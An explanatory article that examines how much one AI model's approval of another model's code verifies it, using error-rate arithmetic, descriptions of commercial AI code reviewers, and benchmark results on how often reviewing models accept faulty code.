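# Does one AI model's review of another's code count as verification?

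## What verification and assumption mean in software

Software verification means checking that a program does what its makers intended. Programmers usually do this by running the program on chosen inputs and by having someone other than the author read the code. Large language models now write much of the code, and software teams increasingly have one model review and approve changes that another model wrote. Whether that approval verifies anything depends on what it is evidence of.

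### Code, pull requests and reviews

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly as written, including any mistakes. A large language model (here, a model) is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text on request, including program code. A coding agent is a model that can also read files, edit code and run commands, so a person can ask for a feature and get back a finished change. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, relayed figures from Meta on how this affects the volume of code. Over a year, the amount of code in each change that a person submitted rose 106%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose 51%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

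Most teams keep one shared copy of their code. To change it, a programmer or agent opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge changes from one branch, or line of work, into another. Colleagues discuss the proposal and may ask for changes before it joins the shared code. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing code, comments and reviews appear under one tab of the pull request and automated test results under another, as GitHub's *Pull requests* explains.

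Teams have good reason to check changes carefully. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), traced 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of them, a change to software already in production had introduced the defect. The figures are old and cover a single industry, but most programmers will recognize the pattern.

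In a code review, a reviewer reads a proposed change and can return findings, each a claim that a particular defect exists, or an approval, a verdict that the code is acceptable. A reviewer who reads the change and says nothing has in effect approved it. Reviews also serve purposes other than catching errors, such as spreading knowledge of the code through a team. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, adds that when an experienced engineer cannot follow a change, the confusion is itself a finding, because it points to code that is too complex or unclear in its intent. The narrower question here is what an approval establishes about correctness.

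Code can be judged correct only against a specification, which states what the code is supposed to do. A specification may run to hundreds of pages or consist of two lines in a request to an agent. If those two lines are vague, a checker has little to compare the code with. In *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, Eisele (2026) says that working with agents at all requires enough specification to make correctness checkable.

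A test is code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. Testers call the source of the expected output the test oracle. It may be the specification, a trusted reference program, or a person who knows the answer.

### Verification, assumption and validation

A check verifies code to the extent that its result depends on whether the code meets its specification. An assumption is a belief about the code that people rely on without such evidence. This is a working definition, worded for the question at hand, and no standards body wrote it. It makes verification a matter of degree, and for a reviewer two error rates fix the degree. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong code that the reviewer approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct code that the reviewer rejects. By Bayes' rule, an approval changes the odds that the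 code is correct as follows:

odds after approval = odds before × (1 − false rejection rate) ÷ false acceptance rate

In a hypothetical project, four out of five changes are correct, so the odds that a change is correct are 4 to 1. If a reviewer approves 90% of correct changes and 30% of wrong ones, approval triples those odds to 12 to 1, and an approved change is correct about 92% of the time. If the reviewer approves 90% of wrong changes too, approval leaves the odds at 4 to 1, and an approved change is still correct 80% of the time, however careful the review sounds.

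Engineers use the word "verification" more broadly. NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions*, part of the agency's software rules, follows the engineering society IEEE in defining it as confirmation that products "properly reflect the requirements specified for them". NASA lists peer reviews and inspections as verification methods in its handbook, and tells engineers not to assume that testing is the only choice. FDA likewise lists code inspections and walkthroughs alongside testing, in a document that remains in effect except for one section on production and quality-system software, which FDA has since replaced. Testers even count reviews as a kind of testing. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus for professional software testers, classes them as "static testing", meaning testing without running the program.

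So nobody can settle the matter by declaring that a review is not verification. By long usage it can be. But both agencies tie the word to "objective evidence", and NASA asks teams to work out the expected result of every verification activity, as a number or as a plain pass or fail. A bare "looks good to me" does badly by that rule whether a person or a model wrote it. (Some standards also regulate how independent the checker must be of the author.)

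Verification checks software against a specification that is taken as given. Validation checks whether the specification describes what people need. NASA's *IV&V Overview* expresses the two as questions: "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" A moving solar array on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter collided with the spacecraft, and the agency's record of lessons learned attributes the collision to engineers not adequately defining or checking the requirements for the zone the array had to stay out of. Comparing code with an inadequate requirement, however carefully, will not expose that kind of problem.

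### A discount at exactly 100

Suppose a shop wants this rule: orders of 100 or more get 10% off. A model writes the following.

```
if total > 100:
    price = total * 0.9
else:
    price = total
```

The code uses `>` ("more than") where the rule needs `>=` ("equal to or more than"). The two versions charge the same price for every order except one of exactly 100, where the customer should pay 90 but the faulty code charges 100. Such errors are common enough that testers have a technique for catching them, called boundary value analysis. According to ISTQB, testers use it because developers are more likely to make errors at the edges of a range than inside it.

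A second model reviewing the change might well catch the fault, since the mismatch is plain to anyone who compares the code with the requirement. If it instead replies that the discount logic is correct, that reply doesn't show whether it considered an order of exactly 100. The team is assuming that the model had the requirement, checked that case, and would have objected to a fault there. The last assumption is weaker when a model wrote the code. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis observes that such code looks plausibly correct even when it is faulty, because a model writes by choosing probable continuations. Spinellis is writing about human readers, but if the same holds for models, an approval partly reflects how the code looks.

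The team could ask for tests instead, and somebody, perhaps the same model, could write them by reading the code. One test might check that an order of 50 costs 50, and another that an order of 150 costs 135. Both pass, but they would also pass on the corrected code, so they don't reveal this fault. A more thorough writer adds a test at 100, sees `> 100` in the code, and concludes that the customer should pay full price. That test passes on the faulty code and will fail once somebody fixes it. ISTQB distinguishes white-box tests, derived from the code's internal structure, from black-box tests, derived from its specified behaviour. White-box tests are useful for reaching every part of a program, but here the writer also uses the code as the oracle, so the team assumes what it wanted to check.

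A test written from the requirement has a different expected answer. The rule covers orders of 100 or more, so an order of 100 must cost 90. The faulty code returns 100, so the test fails.

| Check | Result on the faulty code (`>`) | Result on the corrected code (`>=`) |
|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the change | Approval or finding, depending on the model | Approval or finding, depending on the model |
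| Tests from the code, at 50 and 150 | Pass | Pass |
| Test from the code, at 100, expecting full price | Pass | Fail |
| Test from the requirement, at 100, expecting 90 | Fail | Pass |

Programmers can fill in such a table mechanically with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to the code and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass after a change that should break something, they are inadequate. An engineer who writes as choutos (2026) gives the swap of `>` for `>=` as an example in *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It*. The tests at 50 and 150 would still pass after that swap.

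Even the good test covers only one input, so the code's behaviour on other inputs is still assumed. If the model had written "exactly 100" instead of "more than 100", the code would pass tests at 100 and 99, and only a test at 101 or above would expose the error. ISTQB uses a nearly identical case to show why testers may want a value on both sides of a boundary. Nobody can test every input of a real program, and passing tests never prove that no defects remain. Tests of the flight software for NASA's Mars Polar Lander missed mission-critical logic errors because the test programme had gaps. NASA afterwards recommended testing, at a minimum, across the full operating range of the parameters.

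The test also relies on an unchecked interpretation of the rule. It is unclear whether the shop means 100 before or after tax, and whether delivery counts. Whoever wrote the test picked an answer, perhaps without noticing, and rerunning the test will not reveal that choice, though a reader might notice it. ISTQB lists ambiguities and omissions in requirements, along with missing tests, among the defects that are easier or cheaper to find by reading. A reviewing model that replied "no test covers an order of exactly 100" would have helped the team more than one that replied "correct".

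### Only another opinion, or imperfect evidence

Engineers disagree about how much a second model's approval is worth. Paranj, in *Fallacies of GenAI Development #3*, argues that it adds very little, because the checker fails in the same ways as the author. A second check helps when it fails in different ways from the first. If a writing model and a checking model were each 95% reliable and their mistakes were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of cases, for a combined reliability of 99.75%. Paranj expects something closer to 95%, since the inputs that defeat one model tend to defeat the other. In Paranj's main example, a model writes an access policy whose conditions look restrictive but together let anybody in, and the checking model passes it because it judges the wording instead of working out the logic. Paranj would use model judges for subjective matters such as tone and style, and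 tests, type checkers and proof tools for everything with a definite answer. The percentages are illustrative and the policy example is hypothetical, so neither shows how much two models' mistakes overlap in practice, which would have to be measured.

People on the other side reply that every practical check is imperfect. Tests miss inputs and human reviewers get tired, but people still use their results. FDA concedes that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough, and asks manufacturers for a "level of confidence" that rises with the hazard. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, sets out a procedure based on that view. The model that wrote a change should not also make the final judgement on it, so a different model, starting fresh and unable to edit anything, reports numbered findings. The model that wrote the change must answer each one. If the two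 disagree about a bug, someone reproduces the failure. If a serious objection remains after the permitted number of rounds, it goes to a person, and a person always gives the approval. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, would let agents do most of the reviewing for some changes, provided that a person is responsible for the decision to ship.

OpenAI takes a similar position. Its reviewing model was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that when the model comments on a change within the company, the programmer who wrote it alters the code in 52.7% of cases. They also warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

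That figure is good evidence for the model's findings but no evidence about its approvals, because it leaves out every change on which the model made no comment, including any faulty ones. The two sides disagree less about findings than they seem to, since people can test a finding. For example, someone can place an order for 100 and check the price. An approval of the discount code offers no similar test. Its value depends on how much less often the reviewer approves wrong code than right code, and on whether the errors the reviewer misses are the ones the code's author tends to make.

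## What a reviewing model receives, does and returns

A defect can be missed at any of several steps between a pull request and a model's approval of it. Software gathers material for the review, the model searches it for defects, a filter discards the weaker findings, and the team sees the rest. In December 2025, OpenAI published figures from Trębacz and colleagues on the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* gives a script that a team can use to run a similar review on its own machines.

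### The material

The script first copies the repository (the project's full set of files) with the proposed change already merged in. It then builds a prompt, the text the model reads first, from instructions, the names of the changed files, and the diff. The diff shows each line the change adds or removes, with five unchanged lines on either side of each edit. The model can open the project's other files but cannot alter them.

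According to the instructions, the change comes from "another engineer". That may be untrue, since Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. The reviewer is told to flag only problems that the pull request introduces, put severe ones first, and finish with a verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect".

The prompt doesn't state what the change is for, because the script leaves out both the pull request's description and the request that led to it. If the shop's rule about orders of 100 or more was given in a message to a coding agent, the reviewer has nothing to compare `total > 100` with unless the rule also appears in another file. In a talk about OpenAI's system, Trębacz said that the reviewer will not have the developer's specific intentions and has to make calculated guesses.

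Some products narrow this gap. GitHub's Copilot code review also reads linked issues, which are the written requests and bug reports that a pull request refers to. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, this helps it flag code that looks reasonable by itself but doesn't match the project's requirements. Teams can also write standing rules, such as the example in OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* that every route into a web application must go through the login check. But these rules describe the project in general and seldom cover what a particular change should do.

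### The search

Most earlier reviewing tools gave the model only the diff and perhaps a little code around it. This is fast, but a diff doesn't show a function in another file that depended on the old behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues had people judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Training a model specifically for review improved the results again.

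The judges had a hard job. Trębacz said in the talk that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right, and admitted to dismissing comments on familiar code that an hour's investigation showed to be correct. The direction of the result is still believable, because many defects are not visible in a diff.

Running code matters because the result depends on what the code does, not on how it looks. For example, a reviewer that runs the discount code on an order of 100 gets back the price it calculates. But an approval alone doesn't show whether the reviewer ran anything.

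GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how the reviewer should search. Suppose a change alters a function that decides whether a user may perform some operation. The reviewer should start from the diff and form a narrow question, such as whether any code that handles user requests relied on the old behaviour. To answer it, the reviewer searches for places that call the function and opens only the relevant lines. GitHub's engineers arrived at this routine after a failed upgrade, in which they gave the reviewer newer search tools and instructions meant for a general coding assistant. It began browsing the repository instead of investigating the change, and in their tests, reviews cost more and caught fewer problems. New instructions restored the quality and, in production, cut the average cost by about 20%.

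So the wording of instructions that customers never see can change how many defects a reviewer catches. The search behind the same product's approval may differ from one month to the next.

### When a finding is worth showing

Once the model has a list of possible defects, something has to decide which ones people see. Trębacz and colleagues want to show findings that maximize this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

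P(correct) is the probability that the finding is real, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it isn't. The cost saved is the damage the defect would have done. Somebody has to check the finding whether or not it is real, so the cost of checking always counts in full. A false alarm does further harm, for example by leading people to ignore the reviewer.

A finding is worth showing when the total is above zero, which rearranges to:

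P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a finding takes half an hour and a false alarm damages trust by the equivalent of another lost hour. A bug that would waste five hours is then worth reporting if the reviewer is more than 25% sure of it, while a bug that would waste one hour requires more than 75%. A reviewer that has never seen the shop's rule might put the chance that `>` is wrong at 50%. If the mistake seems likely to waste only an hour, the reviewer shouldn't report it.

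The formula assigns a value of zero to reporting nothing. That is fair if people then check the code as carefully as they would have without a reviewer. If they take silence as approval and skip a test, failing to report a real bug does extra damage, and the threshold for reporting one should be lower. The reviewer has no way to determine which the team will do.

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that it finds. If some code has ten defects and a reviewer posts five comments, four of which identify real defects, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because it expected developers to bypass a slow or noisy tool, which would then catch no defects. The balance depends partly on whether the reviewer is told to report only the most certain and critical problems, as many findings as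 possible, or something in between. A better model can improve both measures at once, as GPT-5.1-Codex did over GPT-5, but each model still strikes some balance between the two.

When OpenAI uses automated checks to train models that write code, it makes the opposite choice and accepts false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what the developer wanted. A clean result from such a checker would be better evidence than one from the product.

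Products also cut the list in cruder ways. On GitHub, Codex posts only findings with a priority of P0 or P1, the top two of the four levels in OpenAI's script. The original version of Bugbot, a reviewer from the company Cursor, read each change eight times with the parts of the diff in random order and discarded any bug found in only one reading. Another model then checked the remaining bugs for false alarms. Voting like this removes a lot of random error, but it is more likely to discard subtle bugs. Suppose the model has a one-in-eight chance of spotting a certain bug in each reading, and the readings are independent. Over eight readings, it has a 66% chance of spotting the bug at least once. If two sightings are enough to pass the vote, the bug has only a 26% chance of being kept.

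### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Developers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests from people. This may be because the comments on Codex's code were wrong more often, or because people are less willing to revise code they didn't write, but the figures don't show which. Either way, the reviewer finds things that developers think are worth fixing.

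As with OpenAI's company-wide figure of 52.7%, pull requests without a comment don't count, and here they make up 64% of the total, or 640 of every 1,000 pull requests by Codex. OpenAI would report the same 36% and 46% whether all 640 were flawless or 200 of them had a serious bug.

Measuring how many bugs a reviewer misses requires a set of known bugs. Trębacz and colleagues used problems that an earlier reviewing model had found in OpenAI's own code and people had confirmed. They measured how many of these the newer reviewer found with different amounts of computation. Even when it used a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code, it found a large share of the severe problems. But it consistently found a smaller share of the known problems in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and the share also fell faster for Codex's code as the reviewer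 used less computation.

Codex may avoid the obvious mistakes and leave subtler ones, or the reviewer may miss the same mistakes that Codex, a similar model, missed. The team suggests only that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. They also conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code, but they base this on how often it raises problems worth acting on, which doesn't count the bugs it misses. In their one experiment on misses, the reviewer did worse on Codex's code. Even that result probably overstates its ability, because the experiment included only bugs that a similar model had already caught.

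Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested Codex on a harder set. Its engineers rebuilt old pull requests that had contributed to real incidents, ran Codex on each, and asked the people who owned the incident whether the comments would have made a difference. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that they said yes for more than 10 incidents, or about 22% of those examined. These changes had all passed review already, so catching a fifth of them is a real gain, but for nearly four in five the engineers did not confirm that Codex would have helped. Because these cases were unusually difficult, the miss rate on ordinary bugs should be lower. The engineers also knew what had gone wrong, which may have made some comments look more useful than they would have at the time.

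Most published figures instead measure how often developers act on a reviewer's comments. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, ranks six products by the share of their comments that developers had addressed by the time the change was merged. Cursor's own Bugbot came first with 78%, and Codex got 45%. Cursor did the measuring, used a language model as the judge, and counted every unaddressed comment as a false alarm, although the developer may only have postponed the fix. More importantly, the ranking doesn't count missed bugs, so a reviewer could come first by commenting rarely and only on obvious problems. The feedback that companies collect has the same gap. A developer who closes a Copilot comment can now mark it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", according to GitHub (2026), but none of these options can record a bug that Copilot missed.

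Reverts, which are merged changes that a team later removes, do reflect missed defects, at least those that somebody notices. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) relays figures from the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The drop is encouraging, but the team's process also includes tests, a build and a separate security review, so the improvement can't be credited to the reviewing model alone.

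### Findings and silence

OpenAI's script requires the model to answer in a fixed format. For the discount code, a useful answer might look like this (the values are invented):

```
{
  "findings": [{
    "title": "Orders of exactly 100 get no discount",
    "body": "The rule covers 100 or more; the code tests total > 100.",
    "confidence_score": 0.9,
    "priority": 1,
    "code_location": {
      "absolute_file_path": "/shop/pricing.py",
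      "line_range": { "start": 1, "end": 1 }
    }
  }],
  "overall_correctness": "patch is incorrect",
  "overall_explanation": "The boundary is wrong.",
  "overall_confidence_score": 0.9
}
```

An approval of the same code might look like this:

```
{
  "findings": [],
  "overall_correctness": "patch is correct",
  "overall_explanation": "The discount logic is correct.",
  "overall_confidence_score": 0.9
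}
```

The team can check the finding by reading the line it cites. The approval gives them nothing specific to check unless its explanation lists what the reviewer examined, which the format doesn't require. The confidence score isn't independent evidence, because the same model produced it.

This is because one example of the code going wrong is enough to prove a finding, while no single example can prove an approval, which claims that the code never goes wrong. Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less work than writing it, because showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a few well-chosen guesses. That is a good reason to expect findings to take little work, but it doesn't apply to approvals, since a reviewer whose guesses reveal no fault may have guessed badly.

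Tuning a reviewer for precision widens the difference. One reviewer could run at two settings on the earlier hypothetical project, where 80% of changes are correct.

| | Talkative setting | Quiet setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes that get a comment | 70% | 40% |
| Correct changes that get a comment | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a change with a comment is wrong | 64% | 83% |
| Chance that a change without a comment is correct | 92% | 87% |

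At the quiet setting, developers have more reason to trust a comment and less reason to trust silence. A change that passes without comment is still more likely to be correct than the average change (87% versus 80%), but the number of wrong changes that pass without comment doubles from 60 to 120 per 1,000 changes.

Reviewing products have moved towards commenting less. GitHub says that "silence is better than noise", and its reviewer posts no comments in 29% of reviews. CodeRabbit, another reviewing product, began posting fewer comments by default, and now reassures users on its help pages that a review without comments did take place.

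Some teams nevertheless treat the absence of findings as a pass. When Codex finds nothing to report, it may post "Didn't find any major issues. Delightful!" In one project this comment was blocking changes, because an automatic rule counted any comment from Codex as an objection. ammario (2025) changed the rule, explaining that such comments "indicate the code is good". The change was sensible, since a comment without an objection shouldn't block anything, but the explanation was too strong. Code with "no major issues" reported could still have minor ones, or problems that Codex missed. GitHub's *The executive's guide* warns managers about this misreading, and Trębacz said that OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer in this way.

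### Two newer reviewers

Anthropic and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, both described their AI code reviewers in 2026. Both reviewers divide the search for problems among several agents, but they handle approval in opposite ways.

| | Anthropic | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Parallel agents, each looking for a different class of defect | Up to seven specialists, for example in security or performance |
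| Filter | A step that checks each candidate against the code's actual behaviour | A coordinating model that drops duplicates, speculation and minor complaints |
| Outcome with no findings | A note that it detected no issues | A formal approval |
| Power to block a change | None by default | Yes |
| Average cost of a review | $15 to $25 | $1.19 |
| Typical duration | 20 minutes | Under 4 minutes |

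Anthropic's *Code Review*, the product's manual, states that the reviewer never approves or blocks a pull request. Its entry among the automated checks always ends as "neutral", whatever the review finds and even if it crashes or runs out of time. Only the entry's title shows such a failure, so a team that looks only for comments could mistake a failed review for a clean one. The reviewer concentrates on bugs that would break a running product and by default doesn't report missing tests, so it wouldn't normally point out that no test covers an order of exactly 100. Teams can add a rule about missing tests in a file of instructions.

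Anthropic's reviewer also reports bugs that were in the code before the change, under a separate label, whereas OpenAI's prompt excludes them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the reviewer found one such bug in a storage project, where it was silently wiping stored encryption keys. But existing code can also take up most of a review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), an account of how the Claude Code team works, mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code, and a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

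Within Anthropic, the share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once the reviewer was in use, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That suggests high precision, even if some engineers ignored bad comments without marking them. Like OpenAI's figures, these don't measure recall.

Cloudflare's AI reviewer can approve code, under rules set out in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The coordinating model approves a change if there are no findings, if there are only suggestions, or if there are some warnings but no risk to the running product. It cancels any earlier approval if several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk, and it blocks the change if there is even one critical finding. The engineers describe this as a deliberate bias towards approval. They also found that the most useful part of each specialist's instructions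 was the list of things not to report. For instance, the security specialist ignores theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

In its first month the system completed 131,246 reviews and averaged 1.2 findings in each, a number its builders deliberately kept low. Engineers overrode it on only 0.6% of pull requests. That suggests its blocks were seldom a serious nuisance, but the override rate doesn't measure mistaken approvals, which nobody needs to override. The system's approvals are weakest for changes that could contain the kinds of defect Cloudflare says its reviewers regularly struggle with. The reviewers can't confirm that every program relying on a changed interface has been updated, and they miss some faults that depend on the exact timing of events.

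The system also reviews small changes less thoroughly. A change of ten lines or fewer normally goes to one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinating model, unless it touches files that look security-related. This saves money on spelling corrections, but the faulty four-line discount code would get the same light review.

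## How well reviewing models tell right code from wrong

The figures companies publish about their reviewing products mostly concern the problems those products flag. To learn how reliable an approval is, researchers have to test a reviewer on code they already know is right or wrong, and measure how often it accepts wrong code and rejects right code.

Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer that approves everything never rejects correct code, and a reviewer that rejects everything never accepts wrong code. Youden's J, a score that the statistician William Youden proposed for medical tests, gives no credit for either trick:

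J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that approves everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin has a J of 0. If a reviewer always reaches a verdict, its J is 1 minus the sum of its two error rates.

### From error rates to the value of an approval

Let p be the share of changes that are wrong before review. The reviewer then approves this share of all changes:

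A = p × false acceptance rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false rejection rate)

In these terms, the earlier odds formula gives the chance that an approved change is wrong as the first term divided by A. Subtracting that from p and simplifying shows how far an approval lowers the chance of a fault:

reduction = p × (1 − p) × J ÷ A

When J is 0, an approval doesn't change how likely the code is to be correct. When two reviewers have the same J above 0, their approvals can still differ in reliability, because A also matters. Suppose a fifth of changes are wrong and two reviewers each have a J of 0.15. If the first approves 55% of correct code and 40% of wrong code, about 15% of the changes it approves are wrong. If the second approves 20% of correct code and 5% of wrong code, only about 6% are. The second reviewer's approvals are more reliable because it rejects more code, including four out of five correct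 changes, which few teams would accept.

### Ten models review finished work

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured both rates on changes to real projects. They mainly wanted to know whether coding agents can work through a long series of requests with nobody checking, so they built BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects.

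To make the requests, a program grouped consecutive changes in each project's history until a group had altered both the code and its tests. It kept a group only if at least one of the developers' tests failed before the group's changes and passed after them. Those tests, along with older tests that had to keep passing, became the request's hidden tests. A model, usually from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, then wrote a specification from the tests without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies compared each specification with the hidden tests. If any of them found a gap, a model rewrote the specification, and Cuadron and Gupta discarded the few on which the three never agreed. Finally, the developers' own code had to pass every hidden test.

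Ten models worked through the chains of requests: four Claude models from Anthropic, three GPT models from OpenAI, two GLM models from Zhipu AI, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. For each request, the agent received the specification and the code from its earlier work, and it decided when its change was ready to submit. The models completed between 66% and 84% of their requests. Most of the failures were wrong code submitted as finished, the kind of error a reviewer is meant to catch.

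For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 pairs of code changes from each of ten models. Each pair holds a wrong change and a correct one. The same model wrote both changes for the same request, in separate attempts. The wrong change either failed the request's own hidden tests or broke an earlier test. The researchers removed anything that identified which model wrote a change, then had each model review all 2,180 changes, for 21,800 reviews. Every review began in a fresh environment with a limit of 60 model calls. The reviewer could write and run tests, and had to accept, reject or abstain.

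| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
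| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

Seven of the reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three from OpenAI were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, though they were much less strict with their own code. For four reviewers, the margin of error around J includes zero. GLM-5.3-Flash has a negative J because reviews that ended without a verdict count as neither acceptance nor rejection. Calculated from its two error rates alone, its J would be 0.08.

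These reviewers performed this badly even though they wrote tests that ran the code in at least 94% of reviews.

In the hypothetical project from earlier, 20% of changes were wrong. That rate is reasonable here too, since the models in BOBA-Bench failed 16% to 34% of the requests in their chains. At that rate, 200 out of 1,000 changes would be wrong and 800 would be correct.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
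|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes approved, of 200 | 154 | 81 |
| Correct changes approved, of 800 | 738 | 333 |
| Chance that an approved change is wrong | 17.3% | 19.5% |
| Chance that a rejected change is wrong | 42.4% | 20.3% |

Approval by Opus 5.5, the best reviewer in the experiment, lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 17%. To bring it down to 5% without rejecting more correct code, Opus 5.5 would have to accept only 19% of wrong changes instead of 77%. Its rejections change the chance of a fault more, doubling it, but more than half of them would still fall on correct code. GPT-6 Astra's verdict makes almost no difference to the chance of a fault, because although it approves only about half as many wrong changes as Opus 5.5, it also rejects most of the correct ones.

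The results for the pairs suggest why. GPT-6 Astra rejected the wrong change and accepted the correct one in 8.6% of pairs. Its error rates imply that it did the reverse in about 7% and gave both changes the same verdict in the remaining 84%. So its verdict seems to depend heavily on the request and very little on which version it was reviewing. Opus 5.5 also gave both changes the same verdict in most pairs, but when its verdicts differed, it was right about five times as often as it was wrong.

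Anthropic's models in the table improved with each release, which is encouraging. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scored 0.03; Opus 5, released in July, scored 0.08; and Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 0.15. OpenAI's models show no such improvement. Three releases are too few for a reliable forecast, but later models could score above 0.15.

### How much the benchmark's design explains

The wrong changes in BOBA-Bench are harder to spot than a random sample of bugs, because the agent that wrote each one had missed the error. This partly matches real projects, where reviewers also see code only after its author considers it finished, and an agent that tests its own work will have removed many of the obvious mistakes.

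The pairing makes the sample harder in another way, though. Each pair comes from a request that the model writing the code got wrong once and right once, so the sample excludes requests that the model handles reliably. When Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents requests one at a time on code that people had written, the agents completed about 95% of them. Many ordinary changes are probably that easy, so a strict reviewer might approve correct routine changes more readily than it approved the correct changes in this sample.

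Pairing passing and failing attempts may also select problems with vague specifications, because a model that sometimes passes and sometimes fails may be guessing between two readings. Suppose the shop's request had said only that "large orders" get a discount, while the hidden tests required one at 100 or more. One attempt might use `> 100` and another `>= 100`. Only the second would pass, but a reviewer who saw only the request could not tell which was right.

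There is evidence against this being the main explanation. Before the experiment, two models attempted the specifications without seeing the tests. For one specification in five, both models failed in up to 16 attempts, so those specifications could have been missing something essential. When they came up in the chains, agents passed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the rest. However, the models that wrote and audited the specifications had all seen the hidden tests, and gaps in a text are easy to overlook when you already know what it should say. Cuadron and Gupta had prepared a human review of 80 requests but had not carried it out when they published.

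Vague specifications could account for part of the false acceptance rate, but they would have to be extremely common to account for most of it. As a rough calculation, if a third of the wrong changes couldn't be identified as wrong from the specification, and Opus 5.5 accepted all of those, it would still have accepted about 66% of the other wrong changes.

Code also counts as wrong if it breaks something unrelated to the request, which was the most common cause of failure for all but one of the models. If the shop's agent adds the discount correctly but stops the program from charging for delivery, a reviewer who compares the new code only with the discount rule will find nothing wrong. Accepting the change is still an error, but it concerns the rest of the program, and the older tests might well have caught it.

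The label "correct" is also open to doubt, because it only means that a change passed the hidden tests. GPT-6 Astra's rates imply that it rejected both changes in about half of all pairs. It may have rejected them for real faults that both versions shared and the tests did not cover, or for failing to meet requirements that nobody had set. The second explanation is more likely because the specifications were supposed to include only requirements that the tests check, but nobody checked the rejections by hand.

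The reviewers were general models in a simple agent program. Trębacz and colleagues found that training a model specifically for review improved its results, so a company's commercial review product may do better than its general model did here. Half of the projects had fewer than about 425 lines of code when their first chain began, and reviewers could do worse on larger projects because they would have more code to search.

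### Reviewers that reject correct code

In other experiments, models have mostly erred in the opposite direction. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models, all older than those in BOBA-Bench, on more than 700 short programming tasks from three public collections. Each task had one correct and one buggy solution. The models had to decide whether a solution met its description and could not run any code.

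When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it accepted 3.7% of the buggy solutions in the largest collection and rejected 35.9% of the correct ones. Its J of 0.60 is four times the best score in BOBA-Bench, even though GPT-4o is now very old. If 20% of the solutions in a project were wrong, only 1.4% of those it accepted would be wrong.

The difference comes largely from the bugs. In two of the collections, each buggy solution is a working function, short enough to read at a glance, with a fault deliberately added. Nobody had tried to remove the fault beforehand. A reviewer's error rates therefore depend on the code as well as the reviewer, and a rate measured on one kind of code is weak evidence about another.

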